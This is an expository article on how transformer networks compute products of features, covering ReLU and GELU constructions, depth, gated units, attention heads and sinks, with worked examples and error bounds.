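# How Transformers Compute Products of Features

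## What a product of features is, and where a transformer could form one

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in almost all present-day language models. It represents each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) as a vector, or list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vectors. The outputs of different parts of a transformer are therefore combined mostly by addition, and a later layer works on the sum of what the earlier layers contributed.

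Some computations need more than addition. Whether the word "good" in a film review counts for or against the film depends on whether "not" comes before it, and the cost of an order is price times quantity. In both cases, the effect of one quantity depends on the value of another. The simplest function with this property is the product, x times y. How a transformer could form such products, and whether trained transformers do, are questions for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of networks to explain their behaviour.

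### The parts of a transformer

The residual stream is the vector at a token position between layers. At any depth, it equals the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel, since it does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its output back through another.

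A feature is a quantity that the model represents, such as how positive a phrase is or whether the text is in French. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, define the term broadly, to cover any geometric structure in a model's activations that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on its expression. The simplest such structure is a direction. On this picture the residual stream h is roughly a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

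h ≈ x₁φ₁ + x₂φ₂ + …

where φ₁ is the direction of one feature and the number x₁ is its strength on the current input. A product of features is a product of two such strengths. Barez and colleagues regard the linear picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have found both many features that fit it and a fair number of counterexamples. A model may also store many more features than the stream has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions are then only nearly perpendicular, and a measurement of one feature picks up a little of the others.

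The linear picture describes how a model stores features, not how it computes them. Even if a model stores x, y and xy along three separate directions, some nonlinear step must have produced xy.

A standard transformer layer consists of several attention heads followed by an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). The MLP layer works on each position separately and computes

W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂.

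Multiplying h by the matrix W₁ gives each neuron a weighted sum of the entries of h, the nonlinear function σ acts on each sum separately, and W₂ combines the results. In the original transformer, σ was the ReLU function, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Attention heads move information between positions. At every position, a head applies linear maps to the residual stream to compute a query, a key and a value vector. To update one position, the head computes attention scores by taking the dot product of that position's query with the key at each available position (in a language model, the same position and all earlier ones) and dividing by a fixed constant. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum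 of them all, which yields attention weights that are positive and sum to 1. The head multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, applies another linear map and adds the output to the residual stream.

### Additive and multiplicative dependence

A function f of two features is additive if f(x, y) = p(x) + q(y) for some functions p and q, which may be nonlinear. Changing x from one value to another then changes f by the same amount whatever the value of y.

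A single linear layer can only add up the separate contributions of its inputs. In *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) note that two inputs therefore interact only additively when they are combined in the usual way, by joining them into one long vector and multiplying by a weight matrix. They contrast this with a layer that has an extra term, zᵀWx, in which entries of the input z multiply entries of the input x. The effect of one input then varies with the other. For example, in the product xy, raising x by one raises the output by y.

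A simple test for non-additivity is the mixed difference,

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

The mixed difference of a function f(x, y) is the effect of switching x on while y is on, minus the effect of switching x on while y is off. For an additive function the two effects are equal, so the mixed difference is zero. For xy it is 1. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) obtains the mixed difference as a discrete version of the mixed partial derivative. Geometrically, the mixed difference is zero exactly when the four points (x, y, f(x, y)) lie on a plane.

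The test's main limit is that it depends on only four points. Tsang and colleagues give ReLU(x + y) as an example of a function that is not additive. Yet if x and y take the values 0 and 1, the mixed difference is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, because x + y is never negative and ReLU leaves it unchanged. With the values −1 and 1, the mixed difference is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. The result also depends on which output is measured. If two features each add 1 to a logit (the raw score that a model converts into a probability), they are additive in the logit, but each multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A claim that two features "interact" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the quantity in which they do so. Tsang and colleagues use the logit when the model is a classifier.

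The word "not" shows why products of features matter to interpretability researchers. Suppose a model gives "good" a sentiment score of +1, "bad" −1, "not good" −1 and "not bad" +1. Replacing "bad" with "good" raises the score by 2 in the plain phrase and lowers it by 2 after "not", so the mixed difference is 4 in size. An additive account with one number for the presence of "not" and one for the adjective fits these four scores best when both numbers are zero, so it predicts zero for every phrase. Someone who had only this account would conclude that neither "not" nor the adjective affects the score. In ordinary text, where negation is less common, the fit would give "good" a positive weight and get the sign of every negated phrase wrong.

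Many interpretability methods are linear in this way. They assign each feature a contribution and add the contributions up. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, argue that linear and gradient-based approximations to the interactions between features offer only weak guarantees of generalisation. They also found a circuit in a small language model that performs this kind of sentiment reversal. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to measure how large a problem interactions are for features from crosscoders, which look for features across several layers at once. For each neuron and token, the method finds the feature that contributes most and measures interaction as the error that the presence of another feature adds at that neuron. This error would be zero if no two features ever contributed to the same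 neuron at once.

### Products and conjunctions

A conjunction, or logical AND, is an output that is on only when two on/off features are both on. If "on" is 1 and "off" is 0, the conjunction of x and y equals their product. Between 0 and 1, the conjunction can differ from the product, because AND can be extended to intermediate values in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* identifies three basic ones: the product xy, the minimum min(x, y), and max(x + y − 1, 0), which is ReLU(x + y − 1).

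| | xy | min(x, y) | ReLU(x + y − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value at (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed difference over the whole unit square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value at (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mixed difference, x and y both from 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mixed difference, x from 0 to 0.5 and y from 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

An experiment that only turns features on and off tests only the corners of the square, where the three functions are identical. It can show that two features interact, but not whether the interaction is a product or a conjunction.

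The product xy, the minimum min(x, y) and ReLU(x + y − 1) also agree when only one feature is graded. For x between 0 and 1, all three equal x when y = 1 and zero when y = 0, so any of them can implement a gate in which an on/off feature y lets x through or blocks it. The functions differ only when both features take intermediate values. The product can then be identified by its mixed difference, which over any rectangle equals the rectangle's area. In the other two functions, x and y interact only along a line (x = y for the minimum, x + y = 1 for the ReLU), and the function is additive on either side of it.

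This matters because some of these functions take far more neurons to compute than others. A single ReLU neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1) exactly, and min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y) needs only one neuron and a copy of x. No finite ReLU network computes xy exactly over the whole square, because such a network is piecewise linear and the product is curved. Jayakumar and colleagues prove a more general result: replacing every linear layer of a ReLU network with a multiplicative layer strictly enlarges the set of functions the network can represent exactly. They also compared how many parameters a one-layer MLP and a multiplicative model need to fit simple functions of two vectors to a fixed error. For gating and dot products, the number of parameters seemed to grow exponentially with the length of the vectors for the MLP, but quadratically for the multiplicative model. For plain sums, the MLP needed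 fewer parameters. These results cover only a single layer and a few toy functions, so they are weak evidence about deep networks, but they suggest that a model with ordinary neurons can save parameters by computing a conjunction instead of a product wherever a conjunction is enough.

### Reducing multiplication to squaring

When a task does need a true product, one identity does most of the work:

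xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

The product xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, because expanding the squares gives (x² + 2xy + y²) − (x² − 2xy + y²), which is 4xy. With x = 3 and y = 5, this is (64 − 4)/4 = 15. The sums and differences are linear, so any layer can form them. The only nonlinear step is squaring a single number, and a neuron computes a function of a single number.

*Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) uses a variant of the identity above, xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2, which takes three squares instead of two, and builds a multiplication unit from a network that approximates squaring. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) gives a four-neuron construction that uses the curvature of a smooth nonlinearity near zero in place of an exact square. The approximation can be made as accurate as one likes.

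### Where a product can arise

The most obvious place for a transformer to form a product is in the neurons of an MLP layer. If a neuron applies a curved function to ax + by, its output includes a multiple of (ax + by)², which contains the cross term 2abxy. The square also contains x² and y² terms, which other neurons have to cancel. ReLU is straight except for its kink at zero, so a ReLU layer must approximate a curve with straight pieces, and its error depends on how many pieces it has.

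An attention head multiplies by definition, because its score is a dot product of two vectors, one linear in the residual stream at the position being updated and the other linear in the residual stream at the position the head draws from. Writing both streams as sums of features turns the score into a sum over pairs of features. Each term is the strength of a feature at one position times the strength of a feature at the other, times a number fixed by the weights. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that the number of pairs can grow quadratically, which makes the scores hard to describe by simple rules. The products in the score are exact, but the head never writes the score into the residual stream, and the score affects the output only through the softmax.

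The head multiplies again when it scales each value by its attention weight, and this time the product reaches the residual stream. The value can carry a feature x from an earlier position, and the weight can depend on a feature y at the current one. Elhage and colleagues stress that the queries and keys, which determine where information comes from, are separable from the value and output maps, which determine what information moves. However, the softmax computes each weight from the scores of all the positions, so a head gives a product xy only to the extent that its weight rises in proportion to y.

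Many newer models have another way to form products in their MLP layers, the gated linear unit (GLU). As Pearce and colleagues define it, each hidden unit in a GLU multiplies one linear projection of the input by a nonlinear function of another. If that function ranges from 0 to 1, the unit acts as a soft gate, which *Feature-wise transformations* describes as selecting which features to pass forward and which to zero out. Without the nonlinear function, the layer is bilinear, and each hidden unit is an exact product of two linear projections. Llama 3, Meta's family of open language models, uses a GLU variant called SwiGLU, according to Barez and colleagues.

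Normalisation layers also multiply, but more crudely. A transformer usually rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each attention or MLP layer. The scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so a feature that grows very strong shrinks all the others. Most analyses ignore this effect, and Elhage and colleagues treat normalisation as a linear map "up to a variable scaling". This is reasonable for many purposes, because a common factor leaves the ratios between features unchanged and cannot pick out one pair to multiply. However, it can produce a non-zero mixed difference between two features that no neuron or head has combined, so an experimenter who finds a small interaction has to rule out normalisation as the cause before concluding that the model computes a product.

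## Building products from ReLU and smooth neurons

The number of neurons an MLP layer needs to compute a product depends mainly on whether both factors vary continuously. If one is an on/off feature, one or two ReLU neurons compute the product exactly. If both are continuous, a ReLU layer can only approximate the product, and more accuracy takes more neurons. Four neurons with a smooth activation function can in theory reach any accuracy, but they need large weights, which magnify rounding errors.

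### Gating a value with an on/off feature

For an on/off feature g and a value y between 0 and 1, the single-neuron conjunction from the previous section is already an exact gate:

gy = ReLU(y + g − 1).

A value that can be negative needs one neuron for each sign. If y lies between −B and B,

gy = ReLU(y − B(1 − g)) − ReLU(−y − B(1 − g)).

When g = 1, the right-hand side is ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) = y. When g = 0, both neurons receive an extra −B, which keeps their outputs at zero.

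A gate that lets x through when p = 1, added to a gate that lets y through when p = 0, computes "if p then x, else y". *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, lists this conditional among the functions that a feed-forward layer can compute exactly. The list also includes the minimum, the maximum and every Boolean function of on/off inputs, but not the product of two real numbers, which the layer can only approximate. A single ReLU neuron can, however, multiply any number of on/off inputs. The product of k bits is ReLU(x₁ + … + x_k − k + 1), since the sum of the bits reaches k only when every bit is 1.

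These formulas are exact only if g is exactly 0 or 1 and y stays within its bounds. If interference from other features lowers g from 1 to 0.9, the two-neuron gate moves y towards zero by 0.1B, whereas a true product would shrink y by a tenth. For y = 0.5, the true product is 0.45, but the gate outputs 0.4 if B = 1 and zero if B = 10. A smaller B reduces this error but lets more of y leak through the closed gate, because any part of y beyond B gets through.

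An exact gate can also help multiply two graded quantities if one is a frequency. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher et al., 2025) uses this to compare polynomials in the counts of different tokens in a text. Suppose every position holds the same number y between 0 and 1, and 3 of the 10 tokens are the letter a. At each position, a ReLU neuron outputs y if the token is an a and zero otherwise. An attention head that weights all positions equally then averages these outputs, which gives exactly 0.3y. Repeating the two steps multiplies the result by further frequencies.

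Sälzer and colleagues also trained transformers to decide whether the number of b's in a text was at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. The models were at least 99% accurate on texts of up to 500 tokens, the lengths used in training, and at least 94% accurate on texts of 501 to 1,000 tokens. These figures do not show whether the trained models multiply in this way. The method does not help to multiply two graded features at a single position, because neither is then an average over on/off values.

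### Approximating the product of two graded inputs

For two graded inputs, the natural starting point is the identity from the previous section,

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

If x and y lie between −1 and 1, then x + y and x − y lie between −2 and 2, and the layer has to approximate u² on that range. The crudest useful choice is 2|u|, which agrees with u² at −2, 0 and 2. Putting it into the identity gives

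xy ≈ (|x + y| − |x − y|) / 2.

The right-hand side equals sign(xy) · min(|x|, |y|). When x ≥ y ≥ 0, it is (x + y − x + y)/2 = y, the smaller of the two. Changing the sign of x or y swaps the two absolute values, which reverses the result's sign. The crudest approximation to the product is therefore a signed version of the minimum, which is one of the standard ways to extend AND to graded values.

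For non-negative inputs, the error is the smaller input times one minus the larger. It is greatest at x = y = 0.5, where the formula gives 0.5 and the product is 0.25. The formula is exact when either input is −1, 0 or 1, so an input limited to these values can act as a gate that negates the other input, blocks it or passes it unchanged. The effect of "not" on an adjective's sentiment requires only negating the value or passing it unchanged.

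Since |u| = 2ReLU(u) − u, the same function takes two neurons and a linear term:

ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x − y) − y.

The linear term needs no neurons, because y is already in the residual stream and a later layer can subtract y when it reads the result.

More neurons allow a better approximation to the square. If the range from −2 to 2 is divided into N equal segments, and p(u) is the function that equals u² at the ends of each segment and is straight in between, then (p(x + y) − p(x − y))/4 approximates the product xy. Each segment has width 4/N, and p is never below u² and exceeds it by at most a quarter of the squared width, which is 4/N². Because p(x + y) and p(x − y) both err upwards, their difference is also off by at most 4/N². After division by 4, the product is off by at most 1/N².

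The function p has N − 1 kinks inside the range, and one ReLU neuron can produce each kink. The layer therefore needs 2(N − 1) neurons, plus a linear term. For N = 2, this construction again gives the signed minimum.

With N = 4, the segments meet at −1, 0 and 1. If x = y = 0.75, the sum x + y is 1.5, halfway between 1 and 2, where the squares are 1 and 4, so p(1.5) = 2.5. The difference x − y is 0, and p(0) = 0. The output is therefore 2.5/4 = 0.625, while the true product is 0.5625. The error of 0.0625 is exactly 1/N², so the bound cannot be tightened. Because p(u) = p(−u) for any N, the output is exactly zero when either input is zero, so an inactive feature cannot create a false product.

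An approximation with small output errors can still represent the interaction between x and y poorly. In a true product, a small increase in x changes the output at a rate of y. In the six-neuron approximation with N = 4, that rate is always a multiple of one half, because it can change only when a neuron switches on or off. If an experimenter changes x and y too little to switch any neuron, the mixed difference is zero, as it would be if the two inputs were simply added, though larger changes would show the interaction.

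### Limits of a single ReLU layer

The construction above is not far from the best that one layer can do. Consider inputs with x = y = t, where the product is t². Along this line, the input to every neuron changes at a constant rate, so each neuron adds at most one kink, whatever combination of x and y it reads. With n neurons, the output has at most n + 1 straight pieces between t = −1 and t = 1, and at least one of them has a length of 2/(n + 1) or more. The best straight line for t² over a length L misses it by L²/8 somewhere. The error is therefore at least

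1 / (2(n + 1)²).

| Segments N | Neurons in the construction | Largest error | Fewest neurons that the lower bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0625 | 2 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.01 | 7 |
| 32 | 62 | about 0.001 | 22 |
| 100 | 198 | 0.0001 | 70 |

In both the construction and the bound, using ten times as many neurons reduces the error by a factor of about a hundred. Better arrangements can reduce the number of neurons needed only by a constant factor. They may still be worthwhile, and a ReLU layer in a trained modular addition model does use neurons that read many different combinations of its inputs. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, proves that replacing ReLU with any continuous piecewise-linear activation that has finitely many pieces changes the required network size only by a constant factor.

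A model with a 512-dimensional residual stream typically has 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer. At 18 neurons per product, such a layer could compute about 110 separate products with moderate accuracy (to within 0.01). It has far too few neurons to compute the products of all pairs of a few hundred features this way.

The construction also relies on biases, the constants that set the position of each kink. ReLU(2u) is twice ReLU(u), so doubling all the inputs to a layer without biases doubles its output, whereas the product of two inputs quadruples. If such a layer correctly gives 0.25 for x = y = 0.5, it gives 0.5 for x = y = 1, where the answer should be 1. Adding neurons does not help, because on the line x = y = t, with t from 0 to 1, any bias-free layer outputs a constant times t. The best constant, about 0.83, still leaves an error of up to about 0.17. The signed minimum has no biases,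 and multiplying it by 0.83 achieves this lowest possible error over the whole square, though it is then no longer exact at −1 and 1. A model whose MLP layers have no biases could avoid this limit by keeping a constant feature in the residual stream.

The approximation fails outside a range of inputs set by the biases. Far enough along any ray from the origin, a ReLU network's output has no more kinks and follows a straight line. In the N = 4 example, the output for x = y = t is 1.5t − 0.5 once t exceeds 1. At t = 2 it is 2.5 instead of 4, and at t = 10 it is 14.5 instead of 100. A wider range requires more neurons. To cover inputs between −M and M, one can divide the inputs by M, apply the same network and multiply its output by M². This also multiplies the error by M², so N must grow in proportion to M to keep the error constant. A network that multiplies well on its training data can therefore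 be badly wrong on inputs only a few times larger.

### What depth adds

A network with several ReLU layers can create kinks much faster, because a later layer can fold the output of an earlier one. Yarotsky used this to approximate the square, starting from the tooth function

T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½) + 2ReLU(x − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Applying T twice gives two teeth, applying it three times gives four, and each further application doubles the number. Write T₂ for T applied twice, and so on. Yarotsky's approximation after m applications is

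x² ≈ x − T(x)/4 − T₂(x)/16 − … − T_m(x)/4^m.

Each new term makes the approximation exact halfway between neighboring points where it was exact before. After m steps, the right-hand side is the piecewise-linear function that agrees with x² at 2^m + 1 evenly spaced points from 0 to 1, and its largest error is 2^(−2m−2).

For x = 0.3, applying the tooth function repeatedly gives 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8. The approximation to x² = 0.09 starts at 0.3 and falls to 0.15, 0.1, 0.09375 and about 0.0906.

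A product requires two such squares. If x and y lie between −1 and 1, then |x + y|/2 and |x − y|/2 lie between 0 and 1, and the difference of their squares is xy. Any error in either square is an overestimate, so the error of the product is again at most 2^(−2m−2). With m = 4, this is about 0.001, and the tooth functions use 24 neurons over four layers, compared with 62 in a single layer. With m = 9, the error is below one in a million, and the tooth functions use 54 neurons, compared with 2,046 in a single layer. Both deep versions also need an earlier layer to compute the absolute values. Depth is therefore useful mainly when the product must be highly accurate.

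The network also has to carry x and the partial sum from layer to layer. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) does this with a parallel channel and obtains a network at most 5 neurons wide, whose depth is about half of log₂(1/ε) for an error of ε. In a transformer, the residual stream already carries such values forward, so the channel costs no neurons. Depth also makes a wide range cheap. Yarotsky proves that the depth needed to multiply numbers of size up to M grows only with the logarithm of M, whereas the width of the single-layer construction grows in proportion to M. (His proof rescales the inputs by 2M. The factor in front of the result should then be 2M², although the paper prints M²/8.)

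A transformer, however, has a fixed number of layers, and each MLP layer contains only one nonlinear step, so each application of the tooth function takes a whole transformer layer. Computing a product with m = 9 would take at least nine layers. Once the available layers run out, more accuracy has to come from width. Yarotsky's lower bound implies that, in a network with H hidden layers, the number of neurons must grow at least as fast as ε^(−1/(2H)) as the error ε shrinks. For an error of one in a million on the product, the bound is about 700 neurons with one hidden layer, 14 with two and 5 with three. Only the first figure is close to a known construction, but the pattern suggests that adding a second or third layer helps far more than adding a tenth.

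Other constructions fall between the two extremes. *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (2017) builds a multiplication network with a fixed number of layers and a growing number of weights. *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (2024) shows how to compute several applications of T in each layer. One wide layer can compute T, T₂, T₃ and T₄ side by side, because each is a piecewise-linear function of x, and the next layer can apply the same four functions to T₄. Three layers with roughly 120 neurons in total can therefore compute twelve successive applications of T, which gives the square to within about 0.00000002. A transformer would have little use for such precision, but the example shows that a network can multiply accurately with a fixed depth of only three layers.

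The folding does not make the method especially fragile either. An error in T(x) doubles with each later application of the tooth function, but the weight of each later term is four times smaller, so in total the error contributes at most half its original size to the result. Training may not find such weights, because the teeth have to line up from one layer to the next and the result improves only if each term has the right coefficient. Existence proofs of this kind do not show how likely gradient descent is to find them. Outside the range from 0 to 1, the tooth function is zero, so the approximation to x² is x, and the network fails there as a shallow one does.

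### Products from smooth neurons

The four-neuron formula of Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* follows from the Taylor expansion of a smooth activation function σ:

σ(u) = σ(0) + σ′(0)u + σ″(0)u²/2 + …

Adding σ(u) and σ(−u) removes the linear term and all other odd powers, which leaves 2σ(0) + σ″(0)u² and smaller terms. Doing this for u = x + y and for u = x − y, and subtracting one result from the other, removes the constant as well. What remains is σ″(0) times (x + y)² − (x − y)², or 4σ″(0)xy. Therefore

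xy ≈ [σ(x + y) + σ(−x − y) − σ(x − y) − σ(y − x)] / (4σ″(0)).

The relative error is proportional to x² + y² when the inputs are small. If σ″(0) is zero, as for the logistic sigmoid, a bias can move the neurons to a point where the function is curved. ReLU has no such point, and because ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) = |u|, the same four neurons with ReLU compute |x + y| − |x − y|, which is twice the signed minimum.

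Many transformers use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, defined as u times the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. Its second derivative at zero is √(2/π), about 0.80, so the divisor in the formula is about 3.19. For x = y = 1, the neurons output GELU(2) ≈ 1.954, GELU(−2) ≈ −0.046 and two zeros. The estimate is 1.909/3.19, or about 0.60, well below the true product of 1.

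The remedy is to use only the part of the curve near zero, by multiplying both inputs by a small number s before the neurons and multiplying the result by 1/s² afterwards. With s = 0.1, the neurons output GELU(0.2) ≈ 0.1159, GELU(−0.2) ≈ −0.0841 and two zeros. Their sum divided by 3.19 is about 0.00993, and multiplying by 100 gives 0.993. The formula becomes exact as s approaches zero. (The paper's text gives the limit as the scale going to infinity, but one of its figure captions has the correct limit.) Lin and colleagues note that gradient descent cannot produce arbitrarily large weights, but that scaling by a factor of about 10 already works reasonably well.

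Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, use a version with three neurons:

xy ≈ √(π/2) · [GELU(x + y) − GELU(x) − GELU(y)].

The three-neuron version approximates a product by scaling GELU(x + y) − GELU(x) − GELU(y). It was built to show that a transformer's weights can implement learning algorithms for linear models, which multiply their own weights by inputs. For a general activation function σ, the expression would also include + σ(0), making it the mixed difference of σ(x + y) as x and y each go from zero to their actual values. That fourth term disappears here because GELU(0) is zero. The three-neuron version uses one fewer neuron than the four-neuron version but is less accurate at the same scale.

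| Inputs multiplied by | Result multiplied by | Four neurons, x = y = 1 | Three neurons, x = y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.598 | 0.341 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.993 | 0.988 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove bounds on the error and weights of the four-neuron version in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, and use them to show that transformers can do arithmetic step by step. If the inputs are at most M in absolute value, the error is below 10sM³/3, and the necessary weights grow only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. The error bound is quite loose, since for M = 1 and s = 0.1 it is 0.33, while the actual error at x = y = 1 is about 0.007. The next term of the Taylor series gives an error of roughly s²xy(x² + y²)/3, so reducing s tenfold cuts the error about a hundredfold.

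Smooth neurons also reproduce how the effect of changing x depends on y, whereas in a ReLU layer that effect changes in steps. *Approximation Capabilities of Feedforward Neural Networks with GELU Activations* (2025) builds products from two approximate squares and bounds the error in both the output and its derivatives. Everywhere in the range, a small change in x therefore changes the output by about y times as much, so an experiment with small changes would detect the product.

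### The price of small inputs

The final multiplication by 1/s² magnifies any noise in the neurons' combined output along with the product. With s = 0.1, that noise grows a hundredfold. The problem comes mainly from errors that arise inside the layer, such as rounding, because the first multiplication shrinks any noise already in x or y together with the signal.

The bfloat16 number format, common in training, keeps only eight significant bits, so rounding can change an activation of about 0.1 by up to 0.00024. With s = 0.1, each neuron's output weight is about 31, so the error in the product could reach 0.008 per neuron, about as much as the error of the formula itself. With s = 0.01, the activations are around 0.01 and the rounding error is at most about 0.00003, but the output weight is over 3,000, so each neuron could add an error of almost 0.1. Shrinking the inputs further would therefore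 make the computed product less accurate, even though the formula improves. A ReLU layer avoids this problem but needs more neurons. Gated units avoid both problems, since two of them can compute xy exactly. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a ReLU-gated layer.

Scaling the inputs down widens the range where the approximation is accurate, but the range is still limited. With s = 0.1, four GELU neurons give about 21.4 for 5 × 5 and 60 for 10 × 10. GELU is almost the same as ReLU for large inputs, so the output eventually grows linearly here too.

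Multiplying more than two graded factors takes still more neurons. Lin and colleagues show that multiplying n variables in a single hidden layer takes at least 2^n neurons, which is 1,024 for ten variables. (The three-neuron formula for two variables uses fewer than four only because GELU(0) is zero.) Multiplying ten factors in pairs takes 36 neurons, four for each of nine products, and four layers are enough if the network multiplies several pairs at once. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* gives a general construction for k factors of size up to M, which divides each factor by M, approximates the product and multiplies the result by M^k. For ten factors of size up to 2, that last step magnifies any error about a thousandfold.

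## Building products from attention

Two attention heads can approximate the product of two features, x and y, without an MLP layer. The feature x sets how much attention a token receives, and y is the value the heads take from that token. The output is exactly proportional to y, so all the error comes from x. In linear attention, which drops the softmax, a single head computes the product exactly.

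### Scores, outputs and exponentials

An attention head multiplies query features by key features to compute its scores, but these scores never enter the residual stream. It then multiplies attention weights by values to compute its output, which does enter the residual stream. The softmax also produces products, because exp(a + b) = exp(a) · exp(b), so contributions that add in the score multiply in the exponential. Suppose 1,001 tokens each have a score of 0, and two on/off features can each add 5 to the score of one of them. That token's attention weight is 0.001 with neither feature, 0.13 with one and 0.96 with both. The mixed difference is zero in the score but about 0.70 in the weight, so the head computes a soft conjunction of the two features even though their contributions to the score only add.

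Multiplying two graded positive numbers u and v in this way would require the residual stream to hold their logarithms. If the token's score is ln u + ln v and n competing tokens each score 0, the token's attention weight is uv/(uv + n). This is close to uv/n when uv is much smaller than n. For uv = 10 and n = 1,000, the weight is about 1% below uv/n.

### The smallest multiplying head

The simplest head that multiplies has only two tokens to choose from: a source token with value y, and a sink token with value 0. If the source's score exceeds the sink's by x, the output is

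y · eˣ/(eˣ + 1) = y / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

At x = 0 the source gets half of the attention, and the output is y/2. Subtracting this y/2 and multiplying the rest by 4 gives

4 · (y/(1 + e⁻ˣ) − y/2) = 2 tanh(x/2) · y ≈ xy(1 − x²/12).

The function tanh(z) is close to z when z is small and levels off at −1 and 1. The result is 2% too low at x = 0.5 and 7.6% too low at x = 1. When x is far from 0, the result is close to 2y for positive x and −2y for negative x. The head itself then outputs almost exactly y or 0, respectively, so it acts as an on/off gate.

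A second head can do the subtraction. Elhage and colleagues emphasise that heads in the same layer work independently and add their results to the residual stream. If one head uses the score x and the other uses −x, the difference between their outputs is tanh(x/2) · y, and the output weights only have to double it.

Scaling down the score makes the product more accurate. If the score is sx instead of x, and the output weights multiply the result by 1/s, the relative error falls to about s²x²/12.

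| x | Shortfall with s = 1 | Shortfall with s = 0.5 | Shortfall with s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 7.6% | 2.0% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 24% | 7.6% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 61% | 32% | 2.0% |

These percentages hold for every y. With s = 0.1, the head gives about 24.5 for 5 × 5, compared with 21.4 for four GELU neurons at the same scale. The head is also only 2% low for 5 × 500, where the neurons would fail badly. The final result is multiplied by 1/s rather than 1/s² because only one factor was scaled down.

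Rounding still limits how small s can usefully be. With s = 0.1 and x = 1, the source's weight is about 0.525. Only the excess over one half, 0.025, carries information about x, and the output weights multiply it by 40. If the model stores attention weights in bfloat16, which has steps of about 0.004 in this range, the weight becomes 0.5234 and the estimate of the product falls from 0.999y to 0.94y. With s = 0.5, the rounded estimate is 0.97y, so a moderate scale works better here than a very small one.

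### Where the two features can be stored

The feature y has to be at a token that the head attends to, because the head takes its values from there. The feature x can be in more places, since it only has to affect the difference between two scores.

| Token that holds x | Token that holds y | How x affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving token | An earlier source token | Through the query |
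| Source token | The same source token | Through the source's key |
| Receiving token | The same receiving token | Through the query, with the head choosing between its own position and the sink |
| Another earlier token | Source token | Through that token's key, with that token as the sink |

In the last arrangement, the other token has a score of −x and must contribute a value of zero. Raising x then shifts attention from that token to the source. This lets a head multiply features from two different earlier tokens, although no score compares those tokens directly. It works well only if few other tokens receive much attention. Otherwise, an earlier layer has to copy x to the source token or the receiving token.

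The score difference can itself be a product of a query feature u and a key feature v. If uv is small enough, the two heads then output approximately uvy, a product of three features.

### Imperfect sinks and longer texts

Trained models contain tokens that resemble this sink. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), tokens that absorb a lot of attention consistently have much smaller values than other tokens. But these values are not exactly zero. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that in models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma families, the sink's value was typically three to ten times smaller than the others in the same head.

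A small constant value c at the sink has little effect on the product. The head's output becomes c + (y − c)/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so the approximate product is x(y − c), or xy − cx. The extra term, −cx, depends only on x and leaves the mixed difference between x and y unchanged. A later layer can cancel it if x is available there.

Sinks arise because softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head has to attend somewhere even when it has nothing to contribute. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves this for a task in which a one-layer model must respond only at a trigger. For its error to approach zero, a softmax model must put nearly all its attention on a fixed token at every position without a trigger. A model that uses ReLU instead of softmax can solve the same task exactly without a sink.

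*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) trained a single attention head to reproduce random input vectors, except those flagged by a fixed gate direction, for which it had to output zero. The head learned to direct the flagged tokens' attention to a sink whose value shrank towards zero. Training therefore produced the gate from the smallest head, with an on/off feature in place of x, but the experiment did not require the head to multiply two graded features.

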